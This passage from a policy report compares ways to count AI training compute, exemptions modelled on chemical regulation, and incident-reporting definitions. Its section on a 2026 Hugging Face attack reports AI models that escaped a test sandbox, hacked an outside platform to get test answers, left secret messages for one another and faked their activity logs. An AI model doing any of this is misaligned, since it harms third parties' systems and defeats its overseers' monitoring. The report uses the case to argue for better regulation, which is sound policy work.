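Casper and colleagues' approach protects better against gaming, but "a project" is a loose unit because research at a large developer feeds into many models at once. They concede that some ambiguity is inevitable. Parameter updates are easier to trace. A workable rule could use Erben and colleagues' boundary, also count private synthetic data as the Commission does, and include the itemised report from Casper and colleagues so that the regulator can see what the developer left out.

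### Modifying another company's model

In the Commission's view, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pre-training run begins. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf and work done after release. But an unconnected company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

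For example, a company takes an open model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The added compute is 56% of the original, so the company becomes a provider. Because the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the company has to notify. If the company had added only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 22%, it would not have become a provider or had to notify.

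The Commission chose a relative measure because giving a model the same amount of extra data takes more computation if the model is larger. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. When the original model's compute is above the relevant threshold, this fallback limit is stricter than one based on the real figure, so companies gain nothing by not asking for it.

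The one-third rule leaves two gaps. First, if the original model was trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can use more than 10^25 without notifying anyone, although a model trained from scratch with that much would need a notice. If the original used 6 × 10^25, the modifier could add almost 2 × 10^25. Second, a model's total compute can cross the threshold without anyone having to notify. If one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 and an unconnected company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The first company never crossed the threshold, and the second added only 31%, so it isn't a provider. The Commission could still designate the model.

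A drafter could close both gaps by requiring notice when a modification uses more than a third of the original's compute, or more than a fixed amount such as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the combined total is above the threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to reach even one-third at present, so the extra filings should be rare. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission has said it may change its approach as the technology develops.

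California's wording produces a different result. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold. On the natural reading, the company that adds 5 × 10^25 to an open model of 9 × 10^25 isn't a frontier developer, because it used only 5 × 10^25 itself. The finished model would be a frontier model, but no one would count as its frontier developer. The state could argue that the statute includes the original run in the total, but the question is unsettled.

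### Six ways to divide a training effort

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares compute structuring to breaking up a large bank transaction to stay below the amount that must be reported. The motives are similar, but people have little reason to split a payment except to hide it, whereas developers have ordinary reasons for most of the ways of splitting training compute described below. Each clause that prevents one of these splits therefore also catches some developers that weren't trying to avoid a notice.

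| Division of the work | Clause that answers it | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Successive stages | Add all training since the weights were random | Models that cross the threshold through years of small updates |
| Parallel parts | Add all training that feeds into the final weights | Merged models that gain little from the extra compute |
| Several cloud providers | Count by model, whoever owns the chips | Unrelated jobs, if the count is by customer instead |
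| Affiliates or partners | Treat companies that develop a model together as one developer | Investors and suppliers with no control over the model |
| A bought or open starting model | Add the compute behind the starting model | Small companies that lightly adapt a very large model |
| Distillation | Count the larger model's contribution | Small models trained on a chatbot's answers |

Developers normally pre-train a model, fine-tune it and then keep improving it. Both the EU and California add up the compute from all these stages. Suppose a developer starts with a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^24 every month. The model passes California's threshold after two and a half years, though no single update mattered much. Filing one more notice would do the developer little harm, but the duties that come with crossing the threshold might do more.

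The opposite problem is more serious. If all later work counts as part of the same model, one notice can cover very large changes. For example, if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the EU's guidelines treat them as a single model despite the gap in their test scores. A rule can require a new notice each time total training compute doubles after the first one, but that wouldn't have caught o1, whose extra training was probably small compared with GPT-4o's. The rule also needs to require a new notice when a later stage of training produces a large jump in scores on agreed tests.

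When parts of a training run happen in parallel, the clause should ignore where the chips are. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers already train across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, mainly because one site may not have enough electricity. A clause that treated the use of several sites as a sign of evasion would catch these well-known models. Adding up the computation avoids this problem because the total doesn't depend on the number of sites.

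Training compute is harder to count when a developer combines several finished models into one. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined weights. Erben and colleagues agree when a developer averages several specialised versions of one model, but they count the shared base only once. If ten versions each add 10^24 FLOP to a base of 5 × 10^25, the total is 6 × 10^25. Counting the base again for each version would give 5.1 × 10^26, more than eight times the compute actually used.

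For models that start from existing weights, or that join several models as parts of a larger one, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component's total. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each could then be combined into one that also counts as 9 × 10^24, although training its parts took 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could hide compute this way but have seen no evidence that any do. Drafters should not copy this recommendation, because it would undo the rule on successive stages when applied to a model that starts from existing weights.

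If the law requires developers to notify and counts all the compute used to train a model, splitting a run across several cloud providers doesn't change whether the developer must notify, though detecting such runs is a separate enforcement problem. If the law relies on each provider to report its own large customers, it can miss split runs because no provider sees the whole run. A law that instead adds up all the compute a customer rents will also count weather simulations, film effects and the daily running of a chatbot.

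California's law counts affiliates' revenue in its test for a large frontier developer, but its definition of a frontier developer refers only to "a person". Two subsidiaries that each used 8 × 10^25 operations to train the same model could therefore argue that neither had passed 10^26. Casper and colleagues define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, which covers partners with no common owner as well as subsidiaries. In the EU, the provider is whoever has the model developed and puts it on the market, which for a consortium is usually the coordinator.

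A partnership clause can cover too many companies. A cloud company that owns a tenth of an AI start-up and sells it computing time has a contract connected to the model but no say in how the start-up trains it. The clause should cover companies that contribute training computation or weights to the same model under an agreement, and leave out those that only supply chips, data or money. It should add up computation separately for each model, so that two subsidiaries working on unrelated models don't have to file together.

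Volunteer projects pool computers over the internet and may have no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues describe models of about 10 billion parameters trained this way across several continents. These are far smaller than the models the thresholds are meant to catch, so for now it should be enough to place the duty to notify on whoever publishes the final weights.

A drafter deciding whether to count the compute behind open starting models has to choose between practicality and completeness. Casper and colleagues exclude other developers' open models, so a company could build on one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and count none of that compute. To close the most obvious loophole, they suggest that a developer count any model it openly released itself within about six months before the new project began. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model and continue training from there with a count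 of zero. But a developer could still wait out the six months, and there is no good reason to exempt its own models at any age, because it knows how much compute they took. The EU's approach, which counts the compute behind the starting weights but exempts small modifications, suits a notification requirement better.

### One effort in three stages

The outcome in most of these cases depends on the unit used to count compute. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a training effort needs 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, split into three stages of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the previous stage's weights. A per-workload rule counts each stage separately, a per-company rule adds up all the training one company does in a year, and a per-model-lineage rule adds up all the training behind the final weights. For comparison, the table includes a harmless case in which a company trains three unrelated models.

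| Situation | Per workload | Per company | Per model lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company does all three stages | 8 × 10^25: no notice | 2.4 × 10^26: notice | 2.4 × 10^26: notice |
| Three unconnected companies do one stage each | 8 × 10^25: no notice | 8 × 10^25 each: no notice | 2.4 × 10^26: notice |
| One company trains three unrelated models from scratch | 8 × 10^25: no notice | 2.4 × 10^26: notice | 8 × 10^25 each: no notice |

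The per-workload rule misses the effort completely. The same rule would catch it at the EU's threshold of 10^25, because each stage is eight times the threshold, and a developer would have to split the work into about two dozen parts to escape. A low threshold makes splitting harder even when the counting rule is poor.

The per-company rule catches the simplest kind of splitting but fails when different companies carry out the stages. It also counts the three unrelated models as one very large model. A leading developer would exceed any useful yearly total every year, so the regulator would learn little more from its notice than that the company exists, as with New York's disclosure statement. A shorter period would make the notice more informative but would let a developer avoid the threshold by spreading out its stages, as the hardware-store buyer in the merger example spread its purchases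 over five days.

The per-lineage rule gives the right answer in all three cases. If one company plans the whole effort, it knows before the first stage that the total will pass 10^26. If the companies are unconnected, the second one crosses the threshold a quarter of the way through its stage, after adding 2 × 10^25 to the 8 × 10^25 it received. It can tell when this happens only if it knows how much compute went into the weights. The law should therefore require anyone who transfers or publishes the weights of a large model to state its total, and should set a strict default, like the EU's, for companies that receive weights without a stated total.

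The rule needs a separate clause for versions that branch from a shared base model. A developer may train one base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and make ten versions from it, each with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Every version then has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a literal lineage rule would require ten notices about largely the same work. One filing for the base model, with a list of its versions, would give the regulator the same information. The list should state each version's own compute, because the regulator should look at any version that received much more training than the others.

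A lineage rule doesn't require proof of motive, which makes it the closest equivalent to adding up a buyer's shares in a merger target. A clause modelled on the merger rule against avoidance devices can remain as a backstop for unforeseen arrangements.

### Distillation under the same rules

A rule that tracks only the weights misses distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student usually starts from random weights, so it acquires much of what the teacher learned without reusing any of its parameters.

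If the model from the previous example uses a trillion parameters for each token, 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to 40 trillion tokens of training data. This model now acts as a teacher and writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student on it takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

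| Counting rule | What it adds up | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| Per workload | The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Per model lineage, following weights only | The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | The student's training, plus the teacher's work if it isn't reusable text | 1.2 × 10^24 or 5.2 × 10^24 |
| EU guidelines | The student's training and the teacher's writing | 5.2 × 10^24 |
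| Per company, if it trained both in one year | All of the company's training, with or without the teacher's writing | About 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Casper and colleagues, if one developer made both | All three | 2.45 × 10^26 |

Under the first four rules, the student falls below even the EU's threshold. The EU rule would cover the student if the developer kept only one token in ten, because the teacher would then have to write 20 trillion tokens, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission counts the discarded tokens.

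When one developer makes both models, the teacher should already have triggered its own notice, which limits the damage. But the guidelines leave the student's status unclear, so a provider could choose whichever reading suited it. They name distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and say that all later development by the same provider belongs to the same model, so the student would share the teacher's classification. Yet the counting annex excludes the teacher's training compute, which would be pointless if the student were the same model.

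If the teacher model belongs to another company, a rule that counts compute per company leaves out the teacher's training. The EU rule covers private synthetic data no matter who generated it, so a company that buys answers from a rival's chatbot has to estimate the compute used to generate them, usually without knowing the size of the rival's model. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on what the company paid.

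The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The legislature later dropped the clause when it brought the law into line with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

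The clause's approach was sound, but its $5 million minimum was too high. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24. The student in the example would cost about $3.6 million, even including the cost of the teacher's writing, so the clause would have missed it. Like any fixed dollar figure, the minimum would also have let larger runs through as computation became cheaper.

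How much a drafter should worry depends on how well student models perform. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics, after training on high-quality synthetic data that took about 2% of its original compute. That is a large gain for so little compute, but it was measured on one narrow test, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects. A student that matches its teacher at finding software flaws might justify a notice, but one that matches it only at school mathematics does not.

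Casper and colleagues propose adding the teacher's full training compute to the student's, which would treat both kinds of student alike. If the rule applied to other companies' teachers, it would also cover a hospital that trains a small model to sort letters using a commercial chatbot's answers. Leaving out the teacher's compute ignores what the student gained from the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to calculate a figure in between, because nobody can measure how much of a teacher's training reaches the student.

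A drafter can replace that calculation with a yes-or-no test. A developer would have to notify if it deliberately trained a model on the outputs of another model above the threshold, aimed to reproduce that model's general abilities, and used more than 10^24 FLOP in total, including the compute used to generate those outputs. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so the hospital and most university projects would be exempt. The clause should apply only to outputs that the developer generated, bought or collected for the purpose, since almost any large collection of recent web pages contains model-generated text.

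## Exemptions and narrow definitions that let risky activity through

Every notification rule has to leave some activity out, either through an express exemption or a definition that doesn't cover it. For example, a distillation clause could spare hospitals and universities by setting a minimum of 10^24 FLOP. Chemical regulation has the longest record of the effects of such exclusions, because the EPA has been exempting some new chemicals from the premanufacture notice for decades.

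### What a company can make without a premanufacture notice

| Exemption | Main conditions | Who decides | What the EPA learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low volume | At most 10,000 kg a year for each manufacturer | EPA, after a 30-day review | Identity, uses, exposures and releases |
| Low release and exposure | Any volume, if almost none reaches people or the environment | EPA, after a 30-day review | The same |
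| Test marketing | A limited trial sale | EPA, within 45 days | A description of the trial |
| Research and development | No more than the research needs, under a technically qualified person | The company | Nothing |
| Polymers | Large molecules with few small fragments; some types don't qualify | The company | How many new polymers the company began making |
| Byproducts | No commercial use except as fuel, as waste or as a source of other chemicals | The company | Nothing |

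A company that wants a low-volume exemption files a short notice, and the EPA has 30 days to review it instead of 90. The limit was 1,000 kg a year when the EPA created the exemption in 1985, and the agency raised it to 10,000 kg in 1995. Until January 2025, a company that heard nothing within the 30 days could start production.

Companies decide for themselves whether the other common exemptions apply. The research exemption has no weight limit. A company must warn the people who handle the substance about known hazards. If it makes more than 100 kg a year, it must also record how much it makes and where the substance goes, but the EPA sees those records only if it asks for them.

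The polymer exemption exists because very large molecules don't easily pass into living cells. A polymer with an average molecular weight of 10,000 or more qualifies if molecules below 500 make up less than 2% of its weight and molecules below 1,000 make up less than 5%. The company takes these measurements itself. It tells the EPA how many such polymers it started making in a given year by the end of the following January, but not which ones.

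A byproduct is a substance that forms while a company is making something else. The company doesn't have to file a notice for a byproduct that it only burns, throws away or extracts other chemicals from. This exemption is easy to defend, since almost every chemical process makes small amounts of unwanted compounds and nobody could file for all of them.

### Low-volume exemptions for PFAS

PFAS are thousands of synthetic compounds with carbon-fluorine bonds. These bonds are so strong that the compounds, or the substances they break down into, hardly degrade in nature, which is why they are called "forever chemicals". Companies use them in non-stick coatings, firefighting foam and chip-making, among many other things.

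By 2021 the EPA had granted about 600 low-volume exemptions for PFAS, each allowing up to 10,000 kg a year. If every holder had produced the full amount, the total would have been 6 million kg a year. Actual production was surely far lower, because companies rarely produce right up to the limit and some exemptions were probably unused. But the rule didn't cap the total, since the limit applied to each substance and each manufacturer separately. A yearly limit also suits PFAS badly, because the compounds persist and the limit doesn't count what was made in earlier years. A company that makes 10,000 kg a year for twenty years can leave up to 200,000 kg in the world.

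The EPA tightened its exemptions for PFAS in steps. In 2010 it barred polymers containing certain PFAS from the polymer exemption. In April 2021 it announced that it expected to deny new low-volume requests for PFAS, saying 30 days was too short to review such complicated chemistry. That July it asked companies to give up the exemptions they already held. A rule of December 2024, in force since January 2025, made all PFAS ineligible for the low-volume and low-release exemptions, so a company must now file a full notice for any new PFAS. The rule also stopped companies from starting production when the EPA hadn't answered, but it left existing exemptions in place.

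This was mostly a gap in the rule, since companies applied openly and the EPA reviewed and approved each request. But the rule did reward one kind of gaming, because a manufacturer can alter a molecule slightly to make a new substance and receive another 10,000 kg allowance. The six hundred exemptions could reflect that habit or the many uses of PFAS, and we can't tell which from the count alone. A limit on each company's total PFAS output would have made the distinction unimportant.

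### GenX at Fayetteville

GenX is the common name for a PFAS that the chemical company DuPont developed to replace PFOA, an older compound used in making non-stick plastics. DuPont filed premanufacture notices, and the EPA worried that the substance would persist and might be toxic in the way PFOA was. At this stage the notices worked as Congress intended, leading to a January 2009 order that let DuPont go ahead if it captured, destroyed or recycled 99% of what would otherwise escape into air and water.

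DuPont's plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina, stands on the Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to the Wilmington area downstream. In 2013 researchers sampled the river where a downstream utility draws its water and found an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre. They published the result in 2016, and a local newspaper publicized it in June 2017. The next month North Carolina set a health goal of 140 nanograms per litre. In April 2024 the EPA set a national limit of 10 nanograms per litre, and the 2013 average was 63 times that.

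By 2017 the plant belonged to Chemours, which DuPont had spun off two years earlier. Chemours told officials that wastewater from GenX production went elsewhere for disposal, and that the GenX in the river came from a different part of the plant. The company made other chemicals called vinyl ethers there, and GenX formed as a byproduct. This GenX had been entering the river since about 1980.

The EPA's 2009 order covered GenX that DuPont made on purpose, but not the same molecule from a neighbouring process at the site, which counted as waste and needed no notice. The site also released GenX compounds into the air. Chemours reported emissions of about 2,300 pounds (just over 1,000 kg) for the whole site in 2017, about a tenth of what the low-volume exemption allows one company to make in a year.

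The byproduct exemption itself doesn't seem to have been gamed here. The discharge began almost thirty years before the order, so nobody can have designed the process to escape it. But North Carolina sued in 2017, alleging that the companies had failed to disclose the discharge when they applied for water permits. In 2019 Chemours settled, agreeing to pay a $12 million penalty and cut its emissions sharply. The flaw in the chemical rule was that the duty depended on why a substance was made, when the harm depends on the substance and how much of it gets out.

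### The Hugging Face attack and California's incident definition

A similar weakness appeared in AI law in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with the usual safety filters off. The test environment's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that the answers to their test might be on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and broke into it. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the attack, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected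 it with its own tests.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The reported remark doesn't include which condition had failed, and the explanations that others have offered don't match. The text in AGORA defines four kinds of incident:

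| Kind of incident | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Nobody reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, nobody reported hurt |
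| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Sharply higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour | Arguable |

The harm requirement is the strongest explanation, and it rules out every kind of incident except deception. The Assembly's paper goes further, describing reportable incidents only in terms of death, injury or a billion dollars of damage, without mentioning deception.

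The exclusion for safety evaluations in California's AI law appears only in the deception category, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

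Later in August, the AI testing organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation that raised the question of whether the models had deceived OpenAI. According to Mission Local, agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for getting round monitoring. The state could answer that the agents were trying to get test answers and that this didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But Snow had spoken about two weeks before the findings came out, and the office's later statement, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable, doesn't address them. Based on the published facts, OpenAI may well have had a duty to report under the deception category, if the law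 covered the models at all.

That condition brings in the compute threshold, because a critical safety incident has to involve a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether either model passed that figure. Epoch's public list in May had only three models above it, and McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic shows that leading models can fall below it. If both of OpenAI's models fell below it, the attack wasn't reportable under any of the four categories, and wouldn't have been even if people had died. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

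The explanations are compatible because a lawyer would ask first whether the model used enough compute, then whether anyone was hurt, and only then, for deception, what the test was for. The word "threshold" has added to the confusion, since it can mean the compute figure or the severity of the incident. Mission Local also quotes the committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, and she could have meant either.

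The review that Governor Newsom commissioned after the summer's incidents came out on 18 November. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), leads with recommendations to expand incident reporting, set state baseline standards for all AI companies, and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown. The baseline standards would indirectly address the problem of scope, because they would also cover models below the 10^26 compute threshold. But the headline recommendations don't include a new compute figure, so they don't support the idea that the state sees the current one as the main problem. None of the recommendations is law yet, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to take them to the legislature from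 January.

SB 53's yearly review, due by 1 January, covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody therefore has a standing duty to revisit the definition that failed in July. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

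OpenAI published what had happened on 21 July and told the European regulator rather than gaming the definition. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state has since sued the company over the attack. But the definition lets a less forthcoming developer keep quiet about a break-out, because it can usually say that nobody was hurt and that it was only a test. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it went back through its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. California's law had required neither the search nor the announcement.

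### A better definition of a reportable incident

OpenAI has asked California to close part of the gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to watch for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) ties the request directly to the July attack in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

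The wording would cover the Hugging Face case, and the word "could" extends it to near misses, which matters because they are far more common than disasters. But the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, it had described another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. That model may not have accessed anyone's confidential information, so the wording might not cover it. Nor might it cover a model that wiped a company's servers without reading them. The proposal also keeps the term "frontier model", which SB 53 defines as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model two-thirds of the way through a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations has used 8 × 10^25, so on a literal reading it is not yet a frontier model.

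A drafter could define a reportable event by what the model did. A developer would report whenever its model accessed a computer system without permission or left an environment meant to contain it, regardless of the run's purpose or whether anyone was harmed. Tests in which the target's owner had agreed to the attack would be exempt. This definition would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but a regulator would learn from reports of trivial escapes that containment in general is weak.

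### Carve-outs in AI rules

The research exemption in the EU AI Act could undermine the Act's notification requirement. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market. Yet providers must notify the Commission when they know a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which is usually long before release. A recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, except models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. A company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house could therefore argue that no duty has begun. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they expect providers to estimate training compute before pre-training, but they aren't binding and no court has ruled on the conflict.

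The exclusion may also matter for incident reporting. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, but a future attack might involve only unreleased models.

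California has no explicit research exemption, but its definition of deployment has a similar effect because it excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer can therefore let outside partners use a model for months, call it evaluation, and owe no transparency report until the public launch. New York's original bill exempted accredited universities doing academic research. This exemption is harmless for now because no university can afford a run of 10^26 operations, but it would become a loophole if a company paid for the run and the university carried it out.

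Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that also meet the revenue test, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. This test misses a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell. It also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $300 million in 2026 and earns $5 billion in 2027 stays outside the heavier duties until January 2028. The legislature partly acknowledged the problem in the law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

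The EU's exemption for open models is much better drafted. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation required of other providers. But the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid giving notice of a run above 10^25 FLOP by promising to release the model openly. This limit is sensible because a developer can't take back published weights. The three state laws contain no exemption for open models.

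The closest equivalent in AI law to the low-volume exemption is the EU's rebuttal procedure, in which a provider files a notification and then argues that its model is an exception. A speech-recognition model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be exempted this way, and the Commission would still know that it existed. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so a provider gains nothing by making a weak one.

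### Four tests for a safe exemption

Each of the failures above suggests a condition for an exemption that a company can't easily turn into a way round the rule.

The low-volume exemption set limits for each substance and each company, but it also needed a cap on the total of all exempt PFAS, because the total was what reached the environment. For training runs, the cap should apply to all the exempt compute that a developer and its affiliates use in a year.

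Exempt activity should also appear on a register. At Fayetteville, the EPA had an order covering one source of GenX, but because of the byproduct exemption it had no reason to know about the other. A one-page entry is enough for a regulator to count how often companies use an exemption and notice when the number jumps.

Exemptions should expire. The EPA's exemptions for PFAS had no end date, so when the agency concluded in 2021 that it couldn't review PFAS in 30 days, hundreds of earlier exemptions stayed in force and it resorted to asking holders to withdraw them. If the exemptions had lasted five years, an average of a fifth would have come up for renewal each year, and the EPA could have let them lapse.

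Finally, the regulator must be able to revoke an exemption without new legislation, and some conditions should end it automatically. For example, an exemption for testing should end if the model attacks another company's servers, whatever the developer intended, because the exemption depends on the test staying inside its boundaries.

| Exemption | Capped in total? | Registered? | Time-limited? | Revocable? |
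|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume chemicals | No, only per company and substance | Yes | No | Yes, one at a time |
| Polymers | No | Only the number | No | By changing the rule |
| Byproducts | No | No | No | By changing the rule |
| State revenue test | No | No | Ends the year after revenue passes $500 million | By statute |
| EU research exclusion | No | No | Ends at market release | By statute |
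| EU open-model exemption | Yes, at 10^25 FLOP per model | No | No | Yes, if the Commission designates the model |
| EU rebuttal | No, but one model at a time | Yes | No | Yes, if the Commission designates the model |

None of them passes all four tests. The rebuttal comes closest, and adding an end date would fix most of its shortcomings. It also lacks a cap, but that matters less because the Commission examines each model.

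A research exemption for training runs could meet all four with fairly little text. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer could do an experimental run above it without the full filing if it first registered the run's planned compute, its purpose and an end date at most six months away. Its registered runs could total at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so if each used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer could register three and would have to file in full for the fourth. The exemption would end at once if the developer used the model for anything beyond the experiment, gave anyone else the weights, or found that the model had acted outside its test environment. The regulator could also withdraw it by a letter giving reasons.

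A research exemption that developers must register for is worth having only where filing a notice triggers other duties, as in the EU. If the notice is a short form with no further consequences, registering for the exemption takes about as long as filing, so a drafter can require notice of research runs too.

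## When notice is due and whether work must wait

A developer that doesn't qualify for an exemption needs to know when to file. The earlier it files, the more a regulator can prevent, but the less anyone knows about the model. A rule could set the deadline at any of five moments.

| Moment | What the developer can report | What a regulator could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| When it reserves chips | Budget, number of chips and rough dates, but often not which model will use them | Everything |
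| Before the large pre-training run | Planned compute, design, data, and test scores forecast from smaller runs | The whole run, before there are weights to steal |
| When training compute crosses the threshold | Compute used so far and early test results | The rest of the run |
| Before internal use | Test results for a nearly finished model | The company's own use, and any release |
| Before release | Full test results and experience from internal use | The release only |

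Chip reservations are a vague signal, since a cloud contract can run for years and serve dozens of models. Crossing the compute threshold is a precise one, but how early it happens depends on the size of the run. At a steady pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP passes the EU's 10^25 threshold a tenth of the way through, while a run of 1.2 × 10^25 passes it five-sixths of the way through.

### The EU's two-week rule

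The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to give notice, counted from the day its model crosses the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. The European Commission expects a notice once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross.

The drafters relied on the fact that large runs need planning. According to *Recital 112*, part of their explanatory text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also wanted the AI Office to anticipate new models and start talking to providers early. They considered this especially important for open models, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

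Relying on advance planning works well for a company's flagship model, because nobody gathers 25,000 chips for 90 days without a written plan. It works less well for a company that moves chips between projects every week on a large cluster it owns, because its allocations are little guide to any single model. The deadline also depends on what the provider knew. If one planning document gives a target of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another mentions a possible 1.3 × 10^25, the Commission may struggle to prove that anyone knew the model would cross the threshold. A drafter could start the two weeks when the company approves a budget or plan whose highest figure exceeds the threshold, since that approval leaves a dated record.

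### The US reporting scheme, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 led to a different design, in which companies report on fixed dates. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning the largest models. In September it proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024).

Companies would have told Commerce four times a year about any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. A report due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. Commerce would then have sent questions about the security of the training process, who held the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, but they could have started training in the meantime.

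A run planned six months ahead would have appeared in two reports before it began. But suppose a company decided on a run just after its April report and started on 1 May. Its next report would have been due on 15 July, 75 days later, after a 60-day run had finished. Requiring a separate notice for any run missing from the last report would close this gap.

After its first report, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters. This is useful because a company hiding a run would have had to send a false statement instead of staying silent. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to report and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about two months of one person's time per company.

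Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. President Trump was able to revoke the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, because Congress had not written the reporting duty into a statute. Commerce had not yet issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

### Waiting periods and gun-jumping

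Merger and chemical law both make companies wait before going ahead, initially for 30 days in most mergers and 90 days for new chemicals. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025) explains that the merger wait gives the agencies time to investigate and ask a court for an injunction before the companies combine, because restoring competition afterwards may be difficult. Acting before the wait ends is called "gun-jumping".

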